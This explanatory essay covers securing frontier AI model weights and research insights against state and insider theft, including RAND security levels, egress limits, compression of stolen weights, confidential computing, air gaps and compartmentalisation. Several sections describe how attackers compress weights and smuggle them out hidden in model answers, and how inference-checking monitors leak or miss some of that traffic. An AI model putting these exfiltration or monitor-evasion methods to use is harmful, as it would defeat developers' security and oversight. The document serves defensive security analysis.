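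David Schwed, an executive at an AI infrastructure company, argues in CyberScoop's *AI security's 'Great Wall' problem* that companies are mistaken to concentrate on securing their cloud servers, because AI systems also depend on outside software, data suppliers and agents that act on what they read. Someone who controls what an agent reads may be able to direct it without breaking in. Schwed compares this to what happened in 1644, when the Chinese general Wu Sangui opened a gate in the intact Great Wall to a Manchu army, which took over the country.

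Schwed cites, as part of his evidence, a finding by the security company Palo Alto Networks that 99 per cent of organisations had experienced at least one attack on an AI system in the past year. He concludes that they are defending the wrong boundaries. But the figure counts attacks and doesn't measure how many of the defences held. His example of the Great Wall also supports walls more than he intends, since by his own account the Manchus had probed for weaknesses for decades before someone let them in. A lab that kept a rival out for even two years would have much of what Aschenbrenner wants from security. Schwed himself calls cloud security necessary but not sufficient.

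### Many routes in, several layers behind

Some simple arithmetic shows why the leak argument is so persuasive. All the probabilities here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

RAND listed 38 attack vectors. Suppose each is an independent route to the weights, with a 2 per cent chance of success in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.98^38 ≈ 0.54

So a lab with a 2 per cent chance each year of losing its weights through each route is more likely than not to lose them within a year, and has about a 90 per cent chance of losing them within three. Cutting the yearly chance on each route to 0.2 per cent lowers the total to about 7 per cent over one year and 20 per cent over three.

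Independence means that success or failure on one route does not change the odds on the others. In practice, the routes share causes. A weak security team, for example, may leave many of them open at once. Successful attacks then cluster in the same years, so more years pass without any. In the extreme case, where all 38 routes succeed or fail together, the yearly chance of loss is only 2 per cent.

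The three-year figure also assumes that each year's outcome is independent of the others. Suppose a lab's true rate is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent per route. The chance of loss over three years is then the average of 90 and 20 per cent, or about 55 per cent. Putting the average rate of 1.1 per cent into the formula would give 72 per cent, which is too high.

Other simplifications favour the defender, because an intelligence service looks for the weakest route and can learn from failed attempts. If 37 routes each have a 0.2 per cent chance of success in a year, the total chance is about 7 per cent. Adding one forgotten backup with a 20 per cent chance raises it to about 26 per cent. Braden and colleagues make the same point about the weakest computer. This is a reason to spend money on finding stray copies before strengthening defences that are already strong.

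The calculation also treats every success as a theft, although an intruder may still have inner layers to get through. Suppose there are three independent ones and each misses 20 per cent of attacks. The share that gets through all three is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

This is the sum that makes defence in depth look so good. But the layers may depend on the same login system, the same supplier or the same administrator. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that one shared failure defeats all three at once. The share of attacks that gets through becomes:

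0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 per cent

That is about seven times as many. Adding layers barely helps, because even eight, the number RAND specifies for SL5, would leave the figure at 5 per cent. Keeping three layers and cutting the shared failure to 1 per cent would lower it to 1.8 per cent. RAND asks for the layers to be independent, which seems from this arithmetic to matter more than how many there are.

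Because failures have common causes, a sceptic who assumes they are independent overestimates the chance that the boundary leaks (54 per cent) and underestimates the chance that the inner layers do (0.8 per cent), which makes the boundary look too weak relative to the alternative.

The table combines the sums on the assumption that the three inner layers, with their 5 per cent shared failure, are behind all 38 routes.

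| Chance of success per route at the boundary | Yearly chance of theft, no inner layers | Yearly chance of theft, three inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | 4% |
| 0.2% | 7% | 0.4% |

If the inner layers stop 94 per cent of attacks and the better boundary stops 90 per cent, as assumed here, a lab with neither protection should start with the layers, as the sceptics advise. With different numbers, the boundary could come first. The advantage of having both depends less on the exact figures, as long as whatever defeats the boundary does not also defeat the layers.

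### How much protection against a state is realistic?

In an online exchange about AI security, a former security professional said that fully state-proof security does not exist. The person who had used the phrase replied that they meant security that would give a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years, which they thought roughly matched RAND's SL5.

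The two then clarified what they meant by "top priority". The sceptic had taken it to mean something as important to the whole Chinese state as its own survival. The other person meant one of the three cyber attacks that China most wanted to succeed that year. The sceptic accepted that this was a lower bar, but still thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a file in use against such an effort for two years.

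Much of this argument depends on the weights being in use. A lab could lock an unused file in a vault on a disconnected drive. But model weights are valuable because chips load them and people or programs send them requests, so someone has to maintain those chips and some connection has to carry the answers out.

The sceptic also said that RAND had left out several standard spying techniques, and that no company would accept the isolation and supply-chain rules. In the sceptic's experience, organisations ask for a high level of assurance, refuse the only measures that could provide it, and then treat a much weaker substitute as equivalent. This is a prediction about how companies will behave more than a claim about what engineers can build, but it may be the more serious objection because a standard can't protect companies that don't adopt it.

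An 80 to 90 per cent chance of holding out for two years means a yearly risk of about 5 to 11 per cent. If 38 independent routes share that risk equally, each can have a yearly chance of success of about 0.14 to 0.3 per cent, so the 0.2 per cent example above would meet the goal. Neither person gave evidence on whether a lab could keep the risk that low, and RAND's experts had not agreed on it either.

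The definition narrows the disagreement. Hardly anyone claims a perimeter can hold forever, so the question is whether the chance of holding for two years is closer to 80 per cent or to 10. A 50 per cent chance would miss the goal but could still be very useful to a developer who needed those two years. A lab that met the goal would still need a plan for the perimeter failing, because if the chance of holding stayed at 80 per cent for every two years, the chance of holding for six would be only about 51 per cent.

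### Insufficient does not mean unnecessary

Rose and colleagues claim that perimeters are insufficient, meaning that an organisation can have one and still lose what it guards. This is compatible with the claim that a perimeter is necessary, meaning that no lab can keep its weights from a capable state without one.

For this reason, another hundred breaches of hardened networks would not refute the claim that a perimeter is necessary. A sceptic would need to find an organisation that had protected something comparably valuable from a top intelligence service for years without a hard boundary. BeyondCorp is not such an example, because it has boundaries of its own. Ward and Beyer also report how smoothly employees moved to the new system, which does not measure how many thefts it prevented. People who call a perimeter necessary also have a gap in their evidence, because a long list of failed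 perimeters cannot prove that nothing else would work.

Two stronger claims would count against building a hardened perimeter at all. The first is that money spent on the boundary is wasted. In the table, improving the boundary cuts the yearly risk by 46 percentage points when nothing is behind it, but by less than 4 points when three layers are already in place. A lab with very good inner security could therefore reasonably spend its next million elsewhere. But the whole expense would be wasted only if serious attackers almost always went around the boundary, through staff, suppliers or the product.

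The Jericho Forum came close to this view. Its founders thought the fixation on perimeters had kept security companies from developing the tools their customers needed. But even a perimeter as leaky as Simmonds's sieve stops some attacks, which leaves defenders with fewer intrusions to investigate. A tight boundary can also close some routes. If it reduced the 38 routes to 10, each still with a 2 per cent chance of success, the yearly risk would fall from 54 to 18 per cent. The charge of waste is more convincing against a wide perimeter around offices and cloud accounts, which gives the best-guarded servers little extra protection.

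The critics of 1994 also claimed that a strong boundary creates false confidence. Google's wide internal access before 2009 is consistent with this, as is a remark by Lynn, reported by CHDS, a US centre for homeland security education, that before 2008 "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". Both are admissions made after a breach. They show that capable organisations can trust a boundary too much, but they don't show that organisations with stronger boundaries are generally more careless inside them.

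Such carelessness could outweigh the benefit of a better boundary. In the table, a lab with the weaker boundary and three inner layers has a 4 per cent yearly risk. If it makes its boundary ten times better and then lets the inner layers lapse, its risk rises to 7 per cent. A lab can check its inner layers by hiring testers to start inside the boundary. The danger is greater for a company that builds the visible parts of SL5, such as the windowless rooms, and keeps postponing the rest.

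## Can the weights themselves be kept inside?

Model weights are much larger than most of what thieves steal from companies, and hardly anyone outside the lab needs them. Customers want the model's answers, which are short. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, therefore argues that capping the data leaving the servers that run a model might stop an attacker from getting the weights out, even if the attacker had taken over all of those servers.

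The essay's author, who claimed no expertise in security, guessed there was a 25 per cent chance that a lab could do this fairly cheaply and well enough to force a thief to enter the building. The author gave about 60 per cent to the weaker claim that restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence. Even if only the weaker claim is right, weights are a partial exception to the sceptics' rule that perimeters leak. But an upload cap works only alongside several other measures, each of which rests on its own assumptions.

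### Fewer copies, narrow interfaces and second signatures

As the forgotten backup showed, a lab benefits from keeping as few copies of the weights as possible. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would put the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each sit in a single building. Only systems that have to read the weights directly, such as those that train, fine-tune or run the model, would go inside. Researchers could not write and run code there on the spot, because every program would first have to be tested and cryptographically signed. Less dangerous models would stay outside the enclaves.

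To keep only a few copies of the weights, a lab must find all the existing ones and manage without most of them, which is hard for a company with many customers. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that providers copy a finished model onto chips in other companies' data centres and leave it in memory there while it answers requests.

People outside an enclave can only query the model through a narrow interface, so someone who stole a researcher's password could misuse the model but not copy it. This assumes that the server does only what the interface allows, but an attacker who finds a flaw in its software may gain control of the server, where the weights sit in readable form. Thiergart and colleagues add that current chips cannot prevent "composition attacks", which get data out by combining several operations that are each authorised.

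Staff occasionally need to move or change the weights, and two-person approval can control when they do. In stronger versions, each person holds part of a cryptographic key, so neither can act alone. Two-person approval stops a thief with one stolen login and makes misuse harder for insiders with legitimate access. It depends on the two people deciding independently and on the second one actually checking the request.

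AI agents weaken both assumptions, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field that draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Two agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, so the same malicious input may fool both. Human reviewers who receive very many requests from agents may start approving them without much thought. Gekker and colleagues prefer careful human review, limits built into hardware, or mathematical proofs about the software.

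### Egress limits

The time a theft takes is the file's size divided by the rate at which data can leave. The rates below are illustrative, and the last column assumes the thief first compresses the file sixteenfold.

| Rate out | 2 terabytes | The same file compressed to 125 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 3.5 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 14 days |
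| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 145 days |

At the highest rate, a thief could take the full file in about three days. At 100 kilobytes a second, the theft would take more than seven months. That would give the security team more time to notice, and the lab may have released a better model by then.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress controls as one of more than 100 security measures, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls were meant to detect and block unusual traffic. Anthropic expected that outbound data rates would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It also reported that building the controls had the side benefit of forcing it to learn how data was leaving its systems.

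Thiergart and colleagues want a stricter version, in which hardware physically limits the connection, so that the cap holds even if nobody detects the attempt. They note that this assumes the weights are much larger than the answers that have to cross the boundary, and that otherwise the lab needs some other control. An egress limit therefore gets weaker if thieves can shrink the weights or if customers need a lot of output.

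### How small can a thief make the file?

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a thief could shrink a model before sending it out. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but these have to work well straight away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it afterwards with more training.

Brown and colleagues worked mainly with two small open-weight models from the Qwen2 family. The smaller one has 1.5 billion weights, normally stored at 16 bits each. They cut this to 1.15 bits each and then retrained the model on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. A model with random weights and the same retraining scored 25.6 per cent, about the same as guessing, so the knowledge must have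 survived in the compressed file.

Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to fourteen. The test score also understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the repaired model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, was about 50 per cent higher than the original's.

The larger model, with seven billion weights, lost much more. Its MMLU score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent at roughly sevenfold compression and to 48.5 per cent at roughly tenfold. But it received only a twentieth as much retraining, so this doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress, and Brown and colleagues suspect they are easier. They base their headline claim of up to a hundredfold compression on a model with 70 billion weights, which they compressed 160-fold with little numerical error in the weights. They did not fully test what that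 model could still do, so the claim is much less well supported than the result for the smallest model.

A lab may also already store its weights at fewer than 16 bits each, in which case a thief would gain less by compressing them. The final size is therefore a safer guide than the compression ratio. At one bit per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 125 gigabytes, however the lab stored it.

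Brown and colleagues considered how compression would affect a theft in which an attacker takes over a public service's servers and hides pieces of the weights in answers sent to fake accounts. They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion weights, up to 200,000 fake accounts among 100 million daily users, and room for hidden data in up to a tenth of the output. The table uses those upper limits in their formula. Its last column uses their assumption of 32-fold compression, a higher ratio than they achieved with little loss.

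| What each account receives in a day | Time to take the full file | Time to take the compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| All that and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

Adding one image a day speeds up the theft about 50-fold, more than the compression does. A lab might therefore gain most by generating images and speech on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send only text. Brown and colleagues suggest this too.

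Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model favours the attacker in some ways. It gives the lab a fixed 0.1 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day, no matter how much data the thief takes, and it ignores the computation needed to compress the weights on a server that someone may be watching.

They also tested three defences:

- Training a model so that its weights are harder to compress raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10 per cent. In the earlier example, that would turn 14 days into 16 at most.
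- Rearranging the weights at regular intervals, without changing what the model does, is meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces stolen at different times. Brown and colleagues found a way to undo the rearrangement and cheaply recovered one layer of a small model. Recovering a whole model at once seemed much harder.
- A forensic watermark hides a record in the weights of where and when the lab stored that copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

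Brown and colleagues favour the watermark because it is effective and takes few resources. It may help a lab trace and close a leak, but it doesn't keep the weights inside.

### How much has to leave?

Redwood Research argued that a lab's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has weights. A common rule of thumb at the time called for about 20 training tokens per weight. If customers wanted far more text than that, Redwood reasoned, the lab would do better to spend more on training a stronger model.

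This looks wrong for a mass-market service. If 100 million people each receive ten pages a day, as Brown and colleagues assume, the service sends out about three terabytes of text daily, more than the two-terabyte file in the earlier example. The proposal's author did expect upload limits to work less well for cheaper, heavily used models, and called the ratio of output to weights the main uncertainty.

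However, the lab can compress the model's answers. In Redwood Research's scheme, an inner data centre runs the strong model and an outer one serves customers. Both have a copy of a weak model whose theft the lab could tolerate. Both can compute the weak model's predictions, so the inner centre only has to send corrections to them. The author thought this might plausibly reduce the output a hundredfold, but was "radically uncertain".

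Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) have since tested some related methods in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. When they asked a model to rewrite its answer concisely and then compressed the result, the answer shrank to about 3 per cent of its original size. That would cut the three terabytes a day to 90 gigabytes, and the full two-terabyte file would take at least 22 days to get out. But a thief who had compressed the file to 125 gigabytes would need only a day and a half, which would undo most of the lab's gain.

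They also tried a more extreme method, based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model drafts an answer and sends a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten one-bit replies have to leave the inner data centre. Across eight sets of problems, the small model then solved between 7 and 72 per cent of the problems that it had first got wrong and a larger model had got right.

Much of this improvement had little to do with the larger model. When the small model answered its own questions, it did almost as well on most of the tests and better on two. The larger model's answers helped most on geometry problems, where they added about nine percentage points. Ten bits can't yet replace a full answer from a frontier model, though concise rewriting looks practical.

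A lab can also check whether its model's answers contain hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a separate, trusted server repeats the calculation with the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. If the original answer contains words the model would have been very unlikely to choose, someone may have tampered with it. Small differences between runs are normal, which leaves a thief a little room to hide data.

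In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, checking the model's output by repeating its calculations reduced the hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model that sends out about a terabyte a day, this raised the estimated time for an undetected theft from about one day to more than 200. The method works only if the attacker has not also taken over the checking server. It would also miss a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, since the repeated calculation would give the same answer.

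*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves on this with a test that a lab can run after every answer while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a fixed level. Some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token still escaped detection over 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 125 gigabytes of weights would take about 33 trillion tokens, which the 200,000 fake accounts would need almost 70 years to collect as text. The weights are protected by their size, but small secrets are not, since a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens to leak.

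Limits on output also don't stop an attacker from using the model where it is. Redwood Research considered such misuse much less bad than losing the weights, because a lab has a chance to discover and stop it.

### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a chip is calculating with them, when ordinary encryption cannot. A protected processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The lab sends the weights only if the signature shows that the chip is genuine and the hash matches approved software. The processor then decrypts the weights in a protected area that neither the rest of the machine nor the cloud company's administrators can read.

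OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all backed this approach, according to Gekker and colleagues. It protects a lab using rented machines against their owner and against anyone who has broken into the surrounding software. The protection depends on the manufacturer having made the chip properly and on the approved software not leaking.

Jain and colleagues describe further limits of confidential computing. It adds roughly 10 to 20 per cent to response times, and most services run without it. On current AI chips, it controls who may read the main memory but does not encrypt the weights stored there, so someone who can tamper with the hardware may still get them. The protected area also ends where the manufacturer's own connections between chips end, and one unprotected machine in a large group is enough to break the protection.

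CloakLM is software meant to make stolen memory harder to use. Standard programs load a model's weights into memory in long, orderly blocks, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out which parts belong together. CloakLM scatters the blocks, as if a library had shuffled the pages of all its books and kept the only index. It also fills the connection between the chip and the rest of the machine with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

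When Jain and colleagues attacked an unprotected system, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, they failed to rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. The defence had no measurable effect on the speed of answers, but it slowed loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, and each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per chip. Frequent shuffling while the model was in use also reduced performance.

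These overheads are low, but the protection is narrow. CloakLM covers weights in the memory of AI chips and on the connections between them while a model serves users. It does not cover training, and it assumes that the main computer and its software are secure, which is no longer true once an attacker takes over the server. Jain and colleagues tested it on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They wanted rebuilding a stolen model to cost more than training a new one, but a rebuilding attempt that failed after eight hours comes nowhere near showing that this holds for an intelligence service that could work on it for years.

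In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues described the remaining gaps in secure hardware. Confidential computing had no common standard for checking that protected chips from different manufacturers worked as intended. Most of the effort had gone into securing finished models while they run, though training involves equally sensitive material. Companies also struggled to manage encryption keys at scale and to investigate incidents inside protected environments, which are designed to keep everyone out.

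One proposed defence against states is a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculations itself. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few fixed commands. If someone opened the device, it could erase its contents. Banks and other organisations already protect encryption keys with similar devices, but those do far simpler calculations than a frontier model requires.

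No such module exists yet. Engineers still need an interface that limits how much each answer reveals about the weights, a chip that can run a model and do nothing else, and a specification for resisting physical attacks by the strongest states. Firms working on tamper resistance estimate their part will take 18 months to four years, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete device is probably several years from production. Even with a finished device, someone could train another model on its answers.

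The experts ranked confidential computing fourth and the secure weight module eighth in importance among the priorities they considered, but neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues still wrote of a timeline of more than five years for reaching SL5, while Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for 2028 or 2029.

### Training behind an air gap

A lab can isolate a training site more easily than a public service because customers don't need access to the training site. Redwood Research suggests training a model in its own data centre, with very strict limits on uploads, and then physically carrying the finished weights to where the model will run. The building would have a single entrance, and guards would search everyone who left. The search is essential because 125 gigabytes fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

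An air gap stops intruders who can only get in through the internet. An attack can still arrive with something the lab needs, as it did on the flash drive at the Pentagon in 2008, and a training site needs enormous amounts of data and a steady supply of software. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a separate area until it passes automated checks, with people reviewing whatever the checks flag. They admit that such checks are still unreliable against skilled attackers.

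Their standard allows one air-gapped network to span offices and data centres in different cities if encrypted links join them. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic, though this may not be enough against a state.

Stricter rules apply to the enclaves that hold the weights. No network may connect two of them directly, and any transfer above the egress limit must travel on an encrypted drive. This is a serious problem for training one model across several sites, which normally exchange large updates throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that couriers could carry the updates between sites once a day, but they accept that training across distant sites may be impossible under their rules. A lab might then have to choose between the largest training run it can afford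 and the strictest isolation.

### What about a model that serves customers?

One objection is that a lab cannot isolate a model that millions of people use. In 2024, RAND called it "currently not feasible" to protect internet-connected models from the most capable attackers, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*. In May 2025, Thiergart still listed as an open question whether a lab could serve a model at all under SL5. The draft standard of March 2026 avoids the problem because the public cannot reach any part of its protected network.

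One reply is to set different rules for different uses. A training site can go behind an air gap, and a model that only the lab's own staff use can sit in an enclave with a very low egress limit. If 1,000 researchers each receive 100 times as much text as an ordinary customer, together they need about three gigabytes a day. At that rate, even a thief who could use the entire connection would need almost two years to extract the full two-terabyte file, or about six weeks to extract a version compressed to 125 gigabytes.

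That sum leaves out AI systems that do research themselves, which could produce far more text than people do. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping most of this output inside the enclave. For example, the strong model could send a short experiment plan to a weaker model outside, which would run the experiment.

Separate rules have an obvious weakness, however. Once a lab copies weights from an air-gapped training site to public servers, they are only as safe as those servers. The air gap still protects the model between training and release. That could matter a great deal if the lab first spends months using the model to speed up its own research, but it matters much less if the lab releases the model within weeks.

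To protect its most capable model for longer, a lab would have to offer the public something else. For example, it could keep that model inside and sell access to a weaker one. Rinberg and colleagues offer a compromise in which the most capable models have the tightest limits and answer the public through a weaker model. Customers would get some of the stronger model's benefit, but results from the question game suggest that very tight limits would remove most of it.

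Another reply is that better protection for public servers is worthwhile even if it falls short of SL5. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues designed their checks mainly to help a lab move from SL3 to SL4. For a service that sends only text, compressed answers, an egress limit and regular checks could together lengthen a theft from days to months or years. These measures need no air gap, and they would still help if the attacker had already taken over the servers.

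## Do insiders and know-how escape any perimeter?

An egress limit protects a model's weights because the file is so large, but it doesn't protect research ideas. At 10 kilobytes a second, a two-terabyte file would take years to send, but a page of notes would take less than a second. A researcher can also remember the idea and explain it to someone in person.

People who doubt perimeters rely heavily on the argument that insiders can carry know-how out. A lab has to let its researchers and contractors through the boundary every day, and some of what they know is worth stealing. The most complete study of the problem is the July 2026 RAND report on algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

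### Why an insight is harder to hold than a file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the method from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. Twenty experts took part in a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten in writing. They judged, yes or no, whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack and whether defences would work. The team combined the judgements on attacks and on defences into separate scores from 1 to 5, then compared the two sets for signs that a draft security level was too weak or too strong. It also interviewed eight experts and took comments on the draft.

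The panel knew much more about security than about AI research. Four participants were security engineers, four led security teams and three specialised in human intelligence (using people to obtain secrets). Only one was an AI researcher, so the panel's judgements are a better guide to how a thief might work than to how a research team would cope with the restrictions.

The 2024 study could recommend that labs keep weights on servers and off laptops, which prevents many kinds of attack at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no equivalent rule for insights. A training method may exist in code, in a design document and in its inventors' memories, and each form needs a different defence. They thought complete isolation might not be feasible.

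They describe four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks:

- how complex it is
- how many people need it for their work
- where it is kept
- whether outsiders can infer it from the finished model

A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is fairly hard to steal. But the most valuable insights are not always the longest to explain. Workshop participants said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

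A lab may reasonably protect its weights and its insights to different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that meets the fourth level for weights but only the second for insights because it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

### Forty-four ways to lose one

The new report lists 44 attack vectors. Thirty-eight come from the study of weights, and six are new:

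- learning from former employees
- elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation towards a secret
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later gives insights away

Some old attacks also become more serious. Someone who bugs a meeting about model weights still has to get the file, but a bug in a meeting about a new training method may pick up the whole secret. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal that contained a listening device, and the Americans did not find it until 1952.

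According to the experts, even amateurs could exploit routes such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, deceived staff and compromised third-party software. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender makes mistakes, which supports the sceptics' view that an expensive perimeter can fail for trivial reasons. It also means a lab can make some of its most useful improvements cheaply, before it builds any shielded rooms.

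The experts were most concerned about human intelligence, which ranges from bribery, blackmail and seduction to careless talk at a conference. As RAND's 2024 scores indicated, few attackers below the level of a state can plant an employee, but almost anyone can approach a former researcher. The experts' claim that attackers of every class can use human routes is therefore more convincing for indiscretion and departing staff than for planted agents. Their ranking of human intelligence as the top concern also reflects what specialists fear, three of whom specialize in this kind of attack, rather than a count of how labs have actually lost secrets.

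### Dividing up the knowledge

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main remedy. They set out five insight security levels, which match the five classes of attacker in the weights framework. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and assumes that the lab also meets the corresponding standard for weights.

| Level | Meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
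|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important devices and networks |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Informal need-to-know sharing and exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, logged transfers, screening of new staff and controls on copying |
| 4 | Standard state operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access and tracking of copied data |
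| 5 | Top-priority state operations | Separate facilities and staff for the most sensitive compartments, and government-style clearances |

A fictional lab illustrates the levels. Its training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power a model needs. Dr Chen, on the data team, wants to know how the recipe's performance depends on the mix of training data.

Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it to her laptop. Anyone who breaks into any of their accounts can take it. At level 2, Chen goes through her manager, and the training team sends only a summary that answers her question. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe prepares the summary and sends it through a monitored channel. The transfer raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything.

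Level 4 requires two people to approve the transfer. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked, and software tracks any document she makes from it. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrative office passes on her question, and the answer arrives on a removable drive under a two-person rule.

The example is a favourable case for compartmentalisation because Chen can do her job with a summary. But researchers often make progress by combining details from several areas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit makes strict separation especially difficult in AI. Some people also need access to several compartments to decide what the lab does next, which makes them obvious targets. An internal AI assistant with access to all the lab's code could also undo the separation by repeating one team's secrets to another.

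Some illustrative arithmetic shows what compartments can do. Suppose 1,000 employees know a recipe and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

If only 30 people know it, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. That is a large gain from a rule that requires no special building, provided the lab can do the work with 30 people.

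Now suppose the lab keeps all 1,000 employees but divides its secrets among ten separate groups of 100. The chance that somebody leaks something in a year is still 63 per cent, but each leak reveals only one group's secrets, and each group has about a 10 per cent chance of a leak.

Compartmentalization helps least with the smallest secrets. A lab can split a long training process among several teams, but an idea that takes three lines to write down will be contained entirely in one compartment. The lab can only limit how many people know it and choose them carefully.

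The experts agreed on the value of compartmentalisation and the danger from insiders, and largely agreed on the first two levels. They disagreed about physical security along professional lines. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence thought them essential against a state. The intelligence specialists have seen more of the attacks these rooms are meant to stop, but they have also worked in organisations that were used to paying for them. Polling more experts from both fields would probably produce the same split.

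### Spies inside the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme to build the atomic bomb, made compartmentalisation a basic rule, so most of his workers did not know what they were making. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, also had fences, guards and mail censors. But its director, Robert Oppenheimer, wanted scientists inside the fence to discuss one another's work, and Groves allowed more discussion than he liked.

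Several people inside were passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, described the design of the plutonium bomb to a courier in June 1945, before anyone had tested one. Theodore Hall, who arrived at Los Alamos aged 18, gave the Soviets information about the same design. Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. David Greenglass, an army machinist, also supplied sketches.

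Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Greenglass received 15 years in the United States. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.

A stronger fence would not have stopped these men, because they were authorized to enter. Stricter compartments might have kept some information from Greenglass, but they would have done less about Fuchs, who needed to know the theory behind the bomb because he worked on it. Better vetting might have caught Fuchs, since British security officials had received reports of his Communist past. Vetting would have had less to examine in the case of Hall, who was a teenager.

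The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949. Spies had obtained the design from one of the most heavily guarded projects of the time, but the Soviet Union still had to build a reactor and produce the plutonium, which took until that year. Historians often estimate that the spying saved one or two years. Both sides of the argument about AI can cite this case.

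### The engineer who uploaded 2,000 pages

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He began stealing documents from the company three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The documents described the chips, machines and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models.

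Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. That averages about six pages a day. In 2023 he founded a company in Shanghai called Zhisuan, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

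The case then took more than two years to resolve:

- In March 2024 the authorities arrested Ding, and prosecutors later expanded the charges to 14 counts.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all of them, seven for economic espionage and seven for theft of trade secrets.
- On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the others.
- On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported.
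- On 19 October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with a Chinese start-up investor.

Ding was still appealing in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

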